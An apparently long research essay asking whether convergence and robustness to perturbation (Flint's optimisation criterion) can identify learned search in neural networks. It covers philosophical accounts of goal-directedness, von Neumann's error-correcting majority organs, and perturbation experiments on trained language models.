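No unit in the network calculates the energy or tries out both of its possible values. Each computes one weighted total and takes the sign, much as Flint's program for √2 moves by the slope without using the function it is minimising. Each update still selects the value with the lower energy, so one could argue that the memory searches as well. Under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which requires an explicitly represented objective, neither use of the network is a clear case of search. Dividing the teams is closer to one, because its weights contain a standard for judging divisions, while the weights of the memory contain the answers. The convergence criterion does not distinguish the two uses by what their weights stand for, because in both the network starts from many states, settles into a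 few, and corrects some disturbances on the way.

An energy that falls at every step does not by itself show that a network has an objective, because any process that reaches its target set in a finite number of steps has such a quantity, namely the number of steps remaining. A researcher who finds a function of the activations that decreases from layer to layer may therefore have found only that the network converges. To show that the function is the network's objective, the researcher would have to show that the network computes it and uses the result to choose.

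### Nagel's ball and the pendulums that followed

Philosophers of biology had the same difficulty with balls in bowls half a century ago. In the 1940s, researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, wanted to explain why it seems right to say that a homing missile or a migrating bird has a goal, without assuming that everything with a goal has a mind. Tugby's *Teleology* sets out the philosopher Ernest Nagel's later version, which has two main conditions. Behaviour is *plastic* if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting positions. It is *persistent* if it compensates for changes that would otherwise stop the system from reaching the goal. These conditions are close to Flint's requirements of a broad basin and robustness to perturbation. Nagel's main example was the water content of human blood, which the kidneys and muscles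 together keep at about 90 per cent.

Nagel saw that a ball in a bowl met both conditions, as did a pendulum set swinging by a gust of wind, but he was unwilling to accept them as goal-directed. Bedau quotes him in *Goal-directed systems and the good* as objecting that the label "would apply to well nigh all processes" and so would not distinguish anything.

Nagel therefore added a condition he called *orthogonality*. In a goal-directed system, the value of one governing variable at a given moment must not fix the values of the others. He illustrated this with the Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms regulate a steam engine's speed. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms. By contrast, the laws of motion tie the force that displaces the ball to the force that brings it back. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*,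 calls this requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau finds it hard to state in a way that gives the right results.

Bedau looks for a counterexample to each reading in turn. If a goal-directed system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated would exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces would exclude most systems that really are goal-directed, since such systems work by balancing the two.

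Nagel's revised condition exempts any balance that the system itself brings about, as the governor does when it is connected to the engine. Bedau replies that a bowl also brings about the balance for its marble, since the marble no longer returns if someone shatters the bowl.

The last of these conditions is that the causal connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is an elaborate device that meets this condition but is still only a pendulum. It hangs from a balloon on a rubber band, above an electromagnet, in a chamber whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

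Bedau's method also works on neural networks. Suppose a researcher took the layer that applies the halving rule to 100 activations and re-encoded its state with a complicated but reversible function that mixes all 100 numbers. The activations would then follow tangled paths, and each one's next value could depend on all the others. Reversing the encoding would still show 100 numbers halving independently, like balls rolling to the bottom of 100 separate bowls. A researcher therefore can't infer search from complicated movement towards a target set.

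Bedau concludes that a system with a goal, unlike one without, behaves in a way that is of value to something. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance using an organ like a marble in a bowl. This marble contributes to a goal, although it moves exactly as an ordinary marble in a bowl does. If Bedau is right, no amount of data about a system's movement could show that it has a goal. His condition wouldn't identify search either, because a learned rule can benefit its users as much as a search can.

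Tugby suggests that Nagel could also have responded by accepting that the ball is goal-directed to a lesser degree than a missile, since Nagel already allowed that systems could be more or less plastic and persistent. Flint and Dovetail take essentially this position. It gives up the sharp distinction Nagel wanted, which also limits its use for detecting search.

Other philosophers required a particular mechanism. Tugby describes one proposal, *negative feedback*, in which a system's output returns as an input that limits it. This excludes the ball but includes a thermostat, which turns the heating off when the room is warm enough without comparing alternatives. Another proposal requires the system to contain a representation of its goal, such as the position of the thermostat's dial. Critics object that a thermostat represents things only metaphorically. But even if they are wrong, a represented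 goal is not enough for search. The layer with the halving rule stores its target in its bias as 0.5c but doesn't compare candidates.

Nagel had a practical reason for defining goals by behaviour. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed if an internal program, such as a genetic one, controls it. Nagel objected that nobody can observe such a program, so people must judge whether a process is goal-directed by something else. Okasha replies that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how observers can tell that it is. Nagel's objection is weaker still for neural networks, because researchers can read every weight and activation, even if they often can't yet say what they mean.

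Nagel was less sure in 1961 that the distinction had an objective basis. Patrick Suppes, in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a passage in which Nagel recalls that before Newton, people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each was moving to its natural place. People already knew where falling bodies end up, but according to Nagel, such classifications changed as knowledge of the physical mechanisms improved.

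## Error correction in feedforward networks

A network can do useful work and pass the convergence criterion without searching. Systems that compute nothing useful also pass by mistake, such as a ball in a bowl or a random network that gives the same output for every input. Researchers could probably tolerate these errors if they were the only ones, because they rarely need to know whether a useless network searches.

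The face recogniser that Flint excludes and the image classifier that seems to fit his definition are both useful. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint gives no argument for excluding the face recogniser, because he is only explaining how optimising systems fit into Eric Drexler's classification of AI systems. NicholasKees and janus take the classifier's apparent fit as a sign that the definition doesn't capture what people mean by mesa-optimisation.

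The description of a classifier narrowing many images down to one class covers only half of Flint's definition. It shows different inputs leading to the same output, but Flint also requires the system to recover from disturbances along the way. A classifier passes some of these tests automatically. If photographs A and B both show cats, and a researcher replaces A's state at some layer with B's, the remaining layers still produce "cat". But a disturbance can also create a state that no photograph would produce, and the description doesn't guarantee what happens then. A network that also repairs such states would fit the whole definition.

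### Majority votes between layers

The simplest network of this kind carries one bit through many layers. Suppose noise flips each stored copy of the bit with probability 0.1 between consecutive layers. A network that keeps only one copy will have the wrong bit 49.4 per cent of the time after 20 layers, which is barely better than chance.

Now suppose the network keeps five copies. Each layer has five units, and every unit reads all five copies and outputs 1 if at least three of them are 1. This is an ordinary artificial neuron, which adds up its inputs, subtracts 2.5 and outputs 1 if the result is positive. The vote goes wrong only if noise flips three or more copies, which has probability

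10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856.

With five copies of the bit, the chance of an error at each layer falls from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and the bit is wrong 14.6 per cent of the time after 20 layers. With 25 copies, it is wrong about three times in a million after 20 layers.

The network's state is one of 32 five-bit strings. Only 00000 and 11111 are *codewords*, the strings that occur when there are no errors. If the encoded bit is 1, the target set is 11111, and the basin of attraction is the 16 strings with at least three 1s. If two copies are overwritten at layer 10, changing the state to 11100, every unit in the next layer counts three 1s and the state returns to 11111. The units do read the overwritten copies, and one more flip would have made all five units output 0, so the disturbance didn't disappear merely because it was unused.

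The same method works for a network that computes with bits rather than only storing one. Suppose two bits are both 1, each stored in five copies, and a layer computes whether both are 1 by comparing the first copy of one with the first copy of the other, and so on. If the states are 01111 and 10111, the result is 00111, which has two wrong copies, one from each input. A layer of majority votes then restores 11111 before the next computation.

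### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The general idea comes from a series of lectures by the mathematician John von Neumann (1952), *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He wanted to know how a machine could work reliably if all its parts sometimes fail, including the parts that correct errors. His basic component, the *majority organ*, reads three lines and outputs whatever at least two of them carry. Suppose each organ malfunctions with probability ε, and each of its input lines is independently wrong with probability η. The output is then wrong with probability

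η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting drives the error rate to one half, and the output is then unrelated to the right answer. If ε is below 1/6 and the error rate starts below one half, repeated voting brings it to a stable level a little above ε. For example, organs that fail 8 per cent of the time can keep the error rate at about 10 per cent. But the votes must be independent, and von Neumann's first method for ensuring this roughly triples the number of organs with each further step in the computation. A chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion organs, and he calls the procedure impractical.

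His second design carries each signal on a bundle of lines. The bundle counts as "on" if, say, at least 80 per cent of its lines are on, and as "off" if at most 20 per cent are. Anything in between is a malfunction. *Executive organs* do the computing and can make errors worse, as in the example with two bits. *Restoring organs* then clean up each bundle by shuffling its lines and taking majority votes among groups of three. If a fraction α of the lines is on before this step, the fraction afterwards is approximately

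α* = 3α² − 2α³.

If 80 per cent of a bundle's lines are on, the share rises to 89.6, 97.0 and then 99.7 per cent over three steps. If 20 per cent are on, it falls to 10.4, 3.0 and then 0.3 per cent. The rule has stable fixed points at 0 and 100 per cent, and the boundary between their basins is at 50 per cent.

A restoring organ therefore meets Flint's definition about as clearly as a ball in a valley with two low points does. Unlike the ball, the organ is there because a useful machine needs it. Gács (1986) states the general requirement that a machine made of unreliable components must actively maintain its stored information, because information stored anywhere during a computation decays.

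### Why a trained network might correct errors

Trained networks run on reliable hardware, so random flips are not much of a problem. But the way they store information may create errors. Researchers often assume that a network represents a *feature*, such as the fact that a text is in French, by adding a vector in a particular direction to its activations. Activations with d dimensions have room for only d directions at right angles to one another. In *superposition*, a network represents more than d features, so some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up *interference*, meaning traces of other features.

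Let f_k be 1 if feature k is present and 0 if it is absent, and let φ_k be its direction, a vector of length 1. The state is a = Σ f_k φ_k, and reading feature k gives

φ_k · a = f_k + Σ f_j (φ_k · φ_j),

where the last sum runs over all the other features. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.01. If 25 other features are present, their overlaps partly cancel and add up to about 0.05. A reading of 0.05 is easy to tell from one of 1.05, so a single layer can cope. But later layers compute with these readings and pass on the errors. If each layer tripled the interference, it would grow from 0.05 to 0.15, 0.45 and 1.35, and after three layers the readings would be worthless.

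Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how a network could stop errors from building up across layers. They want a network of width d to imitate a logical circuit that handles m features at every step, where m is much larger than d. They assume that each feature is either present or absent, and that at most s features are present at once, with s much smaller than d. Under these assumptions, a single layer can work out which pairs of features are present together with only a little interference in the result, so one layer could imitate one step of the circuit. But the errors could grow exponentially over many steps, so they insert an error-correction layer between consecutive steps.

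The correction layer first reads every feature, which gives m numbers close to 0 or 1. It then writes each reading to a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random plus or minus sign for each neuron. A feature that is present adds about +1 or −1 to each neuron in its set, while one that is absent adds only its small error. The layer then rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. This corrects small errors, so a neuron at 1.2 returns to 1 and one at −0.1 returns to 0.

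Rounding works only if the total error at a neuron is less than a third. Each neuron receives readings of about m/√(sd) features. If each reading is off by at most ε, the random signs make the errors partly cancel, and their total is roughly

ε · √(m/√(sd)).

When s is small and ε is about 1/√d, this total stays small enough only if m is no more than about d^1.5, ignoring slower-growing factors. A network 10,000 neurons wide could then handle roughly a million features. Rounding can also fail if three or more of the features present share a neuron, because their true total may be greater than 2. With random sets and few features present, such collisions are rare enough to have little effect on any one reading.

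The output represents the same features with less interference. A network of 2L layers that alternates the two kinds of layer can imitate a circuit of L steps on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which few features are present at every step. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives another construction that removes the accumulated error and so allows any number of layers. It notes that the buildup of errors limited an earlier method to one layer.

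Neither result shows that training produces such layers. Hänni and colleagues design the weights themselves and prove that a network can correct interference. A trained network might not have to, because it might use fewer features or need only a few steps in which errors could build up. They also acknowledge that real features may take more than two values, and that many may be present at once. They cite *activation plateaus* in the language model GPT-2 small as weak evidence of correction in a real model. These plateaus are regions around a normal activation where changes have little effect on later layers.

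If a network works this way, its correction layers meet Flint's definition. For a given set of features, the basin is every state whose readings are close enough to the right values, and the layer sends all of these states to the same output. The network also has far more codewords than the voting network. With 1,000 features, of which at most three are present, it has about 167 million, so it can correct errors and still distinguish a great many inputs.

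### The argument and the case against it

The argument against using the convergence criterion as a test for search has three premises:

1. The criterion accepts any computation whose activations meet Flint's definition.
2. The activations of a feedforward network that corrects errors meet it.
3. A feedforward network can correct errors without searching.

If all three are true, the criterion has false positives among networks that do useful work. The first premise only restates the criterion.

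Each unit in the majority vote only computes a sum and checks it against a fixed threshold. Someone might call this search, and so reject the third premise, because the vote compares two candidates, 0 and 1, and picks the one with more support. By that standard, almost any network of such units searches, and there is little point in asking which ones do. A program could instead correct errors by search, listing both codewords, counting how many bits of the current string differ from each, and choosing the closer one. It would give the same result as the vote for all 32 strings, so the convergence alone isn't enough to tell which method a system uses.

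The image classifier is harder to rule out as a case of search, because its last layer scores every class and the highest-scoring class becomes the output. This looks more like choosing among candidates, although each class's score comes from its own learned weights and not from a single objective applied to all classes. Even if this last step counts as a small search, the earlier layers could correct errors in the same way without it.

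Most defences of the criterion are objections to the second premise. One is that the network has no fixed target set, because it maps some inputs to 11111 and others to 00000. But a building crew with a different blueprint would build a different house, and Flint still counts the crew and its materials as an optimising system. The target set can also include both codewords, so that all 32 strings lead to one of those two. This defence would also exclude search, since the move a chess program chooses depends on the position.

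A stricter version of the defence is more plausible. The crew can still consult the blueprint after someone knocks down a wall, whereas the five copies are the network's only record of the bit. The criterion could require a system to keep a record of its task that the disturbance doesn't affect. This would exclude the voting network, but it would also exclude any search in a feedforward network whose layers read only the current state, since no such network can recover from a swap of states. The requirement also wouldn't exclude all error correction. A designer could meet it by letting every layer read the original bit, which would make the network more robust without making it search.

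Flint's definition does not refer to purposes, so it could apply even if the network corrects errors only as a means to something else, such as recognising a face. When he discusses the tree, he also sets aside the question of whether optimisation needs an intention. Someone might still object that asking whether the correction layers optimise is like asking whether a worker's liver does. Flint would certainly prefer to look at the whole system, but the computer, the classifier and the photograph together still move from many states to "cat" and recover from small disturbances.

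If a process doesn't count as optimisation when it is only a means to a further goal, then much of what people call search doesn't count either. NicholasKees and janus expect a general search process to break a problem into smaller ones, each with its own temporary target. In chess, for example, it might first look for threats that any good plan has to deal with. Finding those threats, like correcting a bit, is only a means to a further goal.

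This defence is partly right, though. In von Neumann's machines, the executive organs produce the answer and the restoring organs produce the convergence. The restoring organs would be the same whether the executive organs applied a fixed rule for recognising faces or compared thousands of chess moves. An experiment that overwrites activations and measures whether they recover could therefore be detecting the restoring organs, which don't show what the executive organs are doing.

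A weaker objection is that a feedforward network stops after a fixed number of layers. The last layer can serve as the time limit that Flint allows. In the voting network every layer applies the same rule, so 20 layers go through the same states as 20 passes of a loop. It would be strange if only the loop could count as optimising. Excluding every computation with a fixed number of steps would also exclude a chess program that looks exactly four moves ahead. A shallow network may have too few layers for some search algorithms, but it could still score several candidates in parallel and pick the best.

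The limit does matter at the end of the computation. Von Neumann points out that a machine whose answer comes from a single organ cannot be more reliable than that organ, because nothing after it can correct its mistakes. But the same is true of a search, since a program that has chosen its move cannot repair the choice if someone then overwrites it.

The last defence is that error correction copes only with small errors, but the same is true of the square-root program, since every basin has an edge. How many errors a network can correct also depends on its design. If someone flips three of the five copies, the network settles on the wrong codeword and stays there, but a network with 25 copies can recover from 12 wrong ones. Demanding more robustness than that would exclude many programs that do search. Suppose a program compares three routes of 12, 9 and 14 kilometres and picks the shortest.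 Changing just one number before the comparison, from 9 to 90, makes it pick the 12-kilometre route.

Flint could instead say that an ordinary face recogniser corrects too few errors to qualify, just as most computer code doesn't survive having its variables overwritten. This may be true of many networks, and only experiments can settle it. But an engineer could take any face recogniser, run three copies of each layer, and pass the median of each activation's three values to the next layer. The new network would give the same answer as the old one for every photograph. If someone overwrote one copy of an activation with any number, the median would remove the error. The convergence criterion might then reject the old network and accept the new one, although both recognise faces by the same rule. The same change would add the same robustness to a network that searches.

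## Perturbation experiments on trained language models

Ordinary language models are not built with majority votes or medians between their layers, so experiments are needed to determine whether they correct disturbances. Since 2023, several groups have overwritten activations or switched off parts of the network in trained transformers and measured what the remaining layers did. They agree that trained models are robust to small disturbances, but it is harder to tell whether later layers correct a disturbance, dilute it or don't use it.

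### Stable regions and activation plateaus

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between the states that two prompts produce at the last token after the first layer. If A and B are these states, the perturbed state is A + α(B − A), where α rises from 0 to 1. For 50 values of α, they measured how far the state after the last layer moved from its unperturbed value.

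In one pair of prompts, the top prediction of Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, was "quiet" after "The house at the end of the street was very" and "a" after "The house at the end of the street was in". For pairs like this, the final state hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it moved at a fairly even rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations fall into *stable regions*, within which small changes have little effect on the output, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region.

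Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books on OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In models with random weights, the final state moved almost in proportion to α. The jump became sharper with training and was sharper in larger models. Stable regions are therefore learned rather than built into the transformer design. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

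Dilution alone would not produce a flat stretch followed by a jump, because it reduces large and small disturbances in roughly the same proportion. Disuse would not produce one either, because a direction that no later layer reads would have no effect at any size. But the flat stretch, or activation plateau, doesn't prove correction. Suppose that replacing A with B moves the final state by 300, while a disturbance of length 1 moves it by 3. The small disturbance has tripled in size, but it seems to lie on a plateau because its effect is only 1 per cent of the full effect. Janiak and colleagues plot each distance as a share of the distance at α = 1, so their curves can't rule out such growth.

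Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested whether plateaus surround any point in activation space or mainly those that real text produces. They moved the last token's state at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, in steps of length 0.5 and counted the steps until the state after the last layer had moved by 20. Plateaus were more pronounced around real activations than around either random points with the same mean and covariance or artificial activations built from the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to break activations down into a few recurring components. Dilution should affect real and random points about equally, so the difference between them suggests that training has made the later layers especially insensitive to noise around the states they normally receive.

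In another test, Giglemiani and colleagues moved 1,000 real activations towards other real activations. The sharpest change came 52 per cent of the way on average, and usually between 30 and 70 per cent. When they moved the activations towards random points instead, the sharpest change came at 65 per cent on average. They suggest that the model treats a mixture with up to about 30 per cent of another activation as the original activation plus noise. If so, the basins are quite wide.

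The same experiments give two reasons for caution. Before the jump, the final distance rises linearly, so even a small disturbance changes the final state. The choice of measure can also create a plateau. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured changes in next-token probabilities, they found a plateau and a jump even when they disturbed the state after the last layer. No later layer could have corrected the disturbance, so the shape must have come from the measure or from the step that turns the final state into probabilities.

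Attention could produce something similar inside the network. It uses the *softmax* function to turn its scores for different positions into weights that add up to 1. If two positions have scores of 5 and 0, their weights are 99.3 and 0.7 per cent, and raising the lower score to 1 only raises its weight to 1.8 per cent. If the scores start out equal, the same change raises the weight from 50 to 73 per cent. Matthew Shinkle suggests in an online comment that this could plausibly contribute to plateaus. A disturbance that affects only a very low score is not removed, but it has little effect until it is large enough to bring that score close to the highest.

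Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim also studied plateaus directly in *Activation plateaus* (2025). Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite it for the finding that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement. This effect would be expected if each layer removed part of the disturbance, as the majority votes do, but it could also occur if each layer ignored small changes.

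### Following a displaced state through the layers

Researchers have to follow a perturbed state from layer to layer to see whether it returns to its course. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) did this in *Transformer Dynamics* with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They first found the two directions in which the residual stream varies most across texts and layers. They then moved the state at the last token of one sentence to various points on the plane of these two directions, starting at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31. They plotted where the state went over the next 12 half-layers.

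When Fernando and Guitchounts moved states at layers 7, 15 and 23, the states tended to come back towards the undisturbed path. States moved at layer 0 often ended up far from it, and those moved at layer 31 recovered even less. They describe the pattern as attractor-like and suggest that the network may be correcting its own errors. In their abstract and discussion they place the effect in the "lower layers", but in their results they describe the recovery as strongest in the middle layers.

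We can learn little from the failure at layer 31, because hardly any computation remains at that point in which a state could return. The recovery in the middle layers is more interesting, but the plane covers only two of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. To put a state at a chosen point on the plane, Fernando and Guitchounts also set all its other dimensions to their average values. This erased the vector's information specific to the last token, and later layers couldn't retrieve it from other positions because those positions don't attend to the last token.

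Different texts also follow much the same path across the plane, so a state could return to the path without returning to the right answer. Dilution wouldn't bring the state closer in absolute terms, so a real return would require later layers to respond. But Fernando and Guitchounts give no figures for how much of each displacement remained, and their results suggest at most that correction may occur along two directions.

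Hahami and colleagues made a more direct measurement in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They added a vector v to the residual stream, then compared the states of the disturbed and undisturbed runs at each later layer. The *cosine similarity* of the two states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, rose back towards 1. The difference between the states, measured along v, shrank roughly exponentially.

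Only the change along v is good evidence of correction. Suppose a disturbance of length 6 is added at right angles to a stream of length 10. The cosine similarity between the disturbed and original streams is then 0.86. If the stream grows to length 100 and the disturbance stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.998 through dilution alone. The disturbance still has length 6 along v, and if that length falls, later layers must have changed what they add. Hahami and colleagues show the decay in a graph but don't give figures for it in the text. They also don't report whether a random vector of the same length decays equally fast, so the later layers may be removing old information in general.

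The effects of v can persist elsewhere in the network even if v disappears from the place where researchers added it. In a five-sentence version of the task, Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one sentence at layer 2. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads at the final token increased their attention most to that sentence in every trial. They also read off the answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. This answer was right 28 per cent of the time at layer 4 and 72 per cent at layer 20, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The original disturbance was fading while information about it was moving to the end of the prompt and changing the model's answer. Measuring only the disturbed sentence would therefore suggest recovery, even though the network as a whole had not returned to its undisturbed course.

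### Features and mixtures of features

If a network corrects errors because it stores features in superposition, it must remove interference without removing the features. A disturbance along a real feature's direction should therefore have more effect than an equally large disturbance along a mixture of two feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this *feature-specific error correction*.

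The main experiments use Gemma-2-9B. The researchers took the last-token activations of 30 short passages of web text, rotated each activation at layer 2 without changing its length, and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. They recorded the angle at which the median movement over the 30 passages crossed a threshold, set at half the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses.

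To find likely features, they compared prompts that differ in one respect. For example, the average difference between the activations for sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home" gives a direction for gender. They made 33 of these *contrastive directions*: 14 for concepts such as wealth and tense, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. They then tested the 318 pairs that overlapped least.

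Suppose two directions d₁ and d₂ cross the threshold at angles α₁ and α₂. A mixture of them has the form cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂, where φ sets the proportions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the angle α at which the mixture crosses the threshold satisfies

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1,

and find the exponent p that best fits the measurements. The equation describes a *superellipse*, a curve that is an ordinary ellipse if p is 2 and comes closer to a rectangle as p increases.

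If the two pure directions cross the threshold at the same angle, an even mixture of them has to be stronger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) to cross it, where strength is the sine of the angle. If p is 2, this factor is 1, so the mixture has as much effect as either pure direction. If p is 3, the mixture has to be 12 per cent stronger. As p grows, the figure approaches 41 per cent, because in the limit the mixture crosses the threshold only when one of its two components is large enough to do so by itself.

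When p is 2, the response depends on a sum of squares. If we rescale each direction by its sensitivity, Pythagoras' theorem implies that this sum is the same for any pair of perpendicular axes, so the pure directions have no special status. The network can still be more sensitive in some directions than in others, but then a mixture of two features it is very sensitive to will have more effect than a single feature it is less sensitive to. Such a network can't be more sensitive to all its features than to their mixtures, least of all when it has more features than dimensions.

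Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested two other kinds of likely feature, along with three controls:

| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive directions | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Components from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
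| Control: directions in which activations vary most (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Control: random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |
| Control: differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, with p about 2.3 across the six models. The controls in the table are for Gemma only. The result also held under changes to the disturbed layer, the measured layer, the threshold and the source of the text. The effect is consistent but small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture has to be only about 5 per cent stronger than a pure direction.

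The true effect may be larger, because contrastive directions are unlikely to match the model's features exactly. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. They also tested a small artificial error-correcting network whose features they knew in advance. In that network, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The network is too unlike a language model for these numbers to carry over directly, but it shows that imperfect directions can lead to an underestimate of p.

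The choice of controls matters a great deal in these experiments. Researchers had thought that a sparse autoencoder's errors in reconstructing an activation disturbed GPT-2's predictions abnormally strongly. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim showed that the effect no longer looked abnormal when compared with better-chosen directions. The randomly paired differences in the table also serve as controls.

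A value of p above 2 is hard to explain by dilution or disuse alone. If later layers only shrank or ignored a disturbance by a fixed proportion in each direction, the response would be a sum of squares and p would be 2. The later layers must therefore treat small and large components differently. They could remove small components, which would be correction, or respond to each feature only above a threshold, which would leave the small components in the stream. Measuring the total movement at the second-to-last layer doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

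Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might reflect a learned robustness unrelated to error correction, or a tendency to return unusual activations to the smaller set that real text produces. Plateaus may also need no special explanation, because many slightly different texts have the same likely continuation, and a network that predicts it well has to give similar outputs for similar states. Under any of these explanations, the network can be robust without comparing candidates.

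### Layers that undo the previous layer's work

Researchers first noticed later layers compensating for earlier ones when they disabled parts of a model. This *self-repair* includes the Hydra effect, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues described in 2023, and the compensation for deleted attention heads that other researchers studied in 2024. But disabling a component puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so the compensation might be a side effect of that state and might not occur in normal use.

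In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in unperturbed models. For about 100,000 tokens of text, they recorded the vector each layer added to the residual stream and calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors from every pair of layers. In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to add opposing vectors, with a mean similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart mostly added unrelated vectors or reinforced each other. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each of these models and absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

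If two layers add vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of what the first added. This is far more than chance would produce. For random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the similarity has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.016, so even −0.1 is more than six standard deviations away. Patrawala and colleagues also accounted for each layer tending to add vectors in certain directions, by randomly pairing vectors that the two layers normally add. A typical case was still about three standard deviations from what these random pairings would predict.

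Like stable regions, the effect develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5 per cent of the way through and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. It also varies between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered an average of 12.4 such cancellations across the layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation marks generally had high counts. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is because the meaning of these tokens depends more on the surrounding text.

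Two layers could add opposing vectors because both respond to something earlier, so Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer responds to the other. They multiplied one layer's addition by various factors before passing it to the next layer. The next layer opposed the addition more strongly as they enlarged it, but the opposition began to weaken once they had more than doubled the original, which suggests that this kind of correction has a limited range. When they removed the addition entirely, the next layer often added something in the same direction, apparently replacing what was missing. This effect was clearest in the early layers.

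To see which parts of an addition the next layer cancels, they used the matrix J, which describes how a layer's own addition changes when its input changes slightly. They made J symmetric by averaging it with its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), then found the *eigenvectors* of the result, which are the directions that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses. Each eigenvector has an *eigenvalue*, the number the matrix multiplies it by. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer removes everything it receives in that direction, 0 means it leaves the component unchanged, and 0.5 means it adds half as much again.

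They did this for 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other. In each case they looked at the 50 directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's addition, which together accounted for more than 15 per cent of its variance. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5. In 50 other cases, where neighbouring layers did not oppose each other, the eigenvalues clustered near 0. So the next layer cancels some parts of what it receives almost completely and strengthens others, rather than weakening all of it equally.

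This is the clearest evidence of correction in these experiments. Dilution can't explain it, because the next layer changes what it adds, and disuse would give eigenvalues near 0. But making J symmetric hides whatever the layer writes at right angles to the part it removes. With an eigenvalue of −1, nothing remains in the original direction, but the layer may have stored related information in another one. The layer also mostly cancels the model's own normal output, not an outside disturbance. To meet Flint's definition, the network would have to return to the same target set after a disturbance, and an experiment on two neighbouring layers can't show that.

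### Whether "propose and reject" describes search

Patrawala and colleagues offer an explanation that sounds a lot like search. Under their *propose-and-reject* hypothesis, one layer proposes several features and the next uses the context to remove those that don't fit. For example, when the model reads "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million". They say they haven't tested this hypothesis.

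Their measurements are also compatible with simpler processes. For example, a rule that multiplies a number by −0.5 at each step turns 8 into −4, then 2, then −1, so the successive additions are −12, 6 and −3. Each addition reverses half of the previous one, so larger additions lead to larger reversals. The rule repeatedly overshoots zero, but it involves no candidates to reject. It can't reproduce everything that Patrawala and colleagues found, such as the mixture of cancelled and strengthened directions, but it shows that opposition between successive steps is poor evidence for selection.

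Even if the hypothesis is correct, the rejection could be a heuristic. A layer could have a separate rule for each feature, such as "remove 'thousand' if the number has two commas". Each rule would check its feature against the context without comparing it with the other features. Similarly, a spam filter can delete messages that contain certain words without searching for the best email.

To show that the model selects among candidates, researchers would first have to identify the vectors for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and show that one layer adds them and the next removes some of them. They could then delete "million" from the residual stream before the next layer. If that layer applies a separate rule to each feature, it should remove "thousand" as usual. If the features compete, "thousand" should be more likely to remain, because its strongest competitor is absent.

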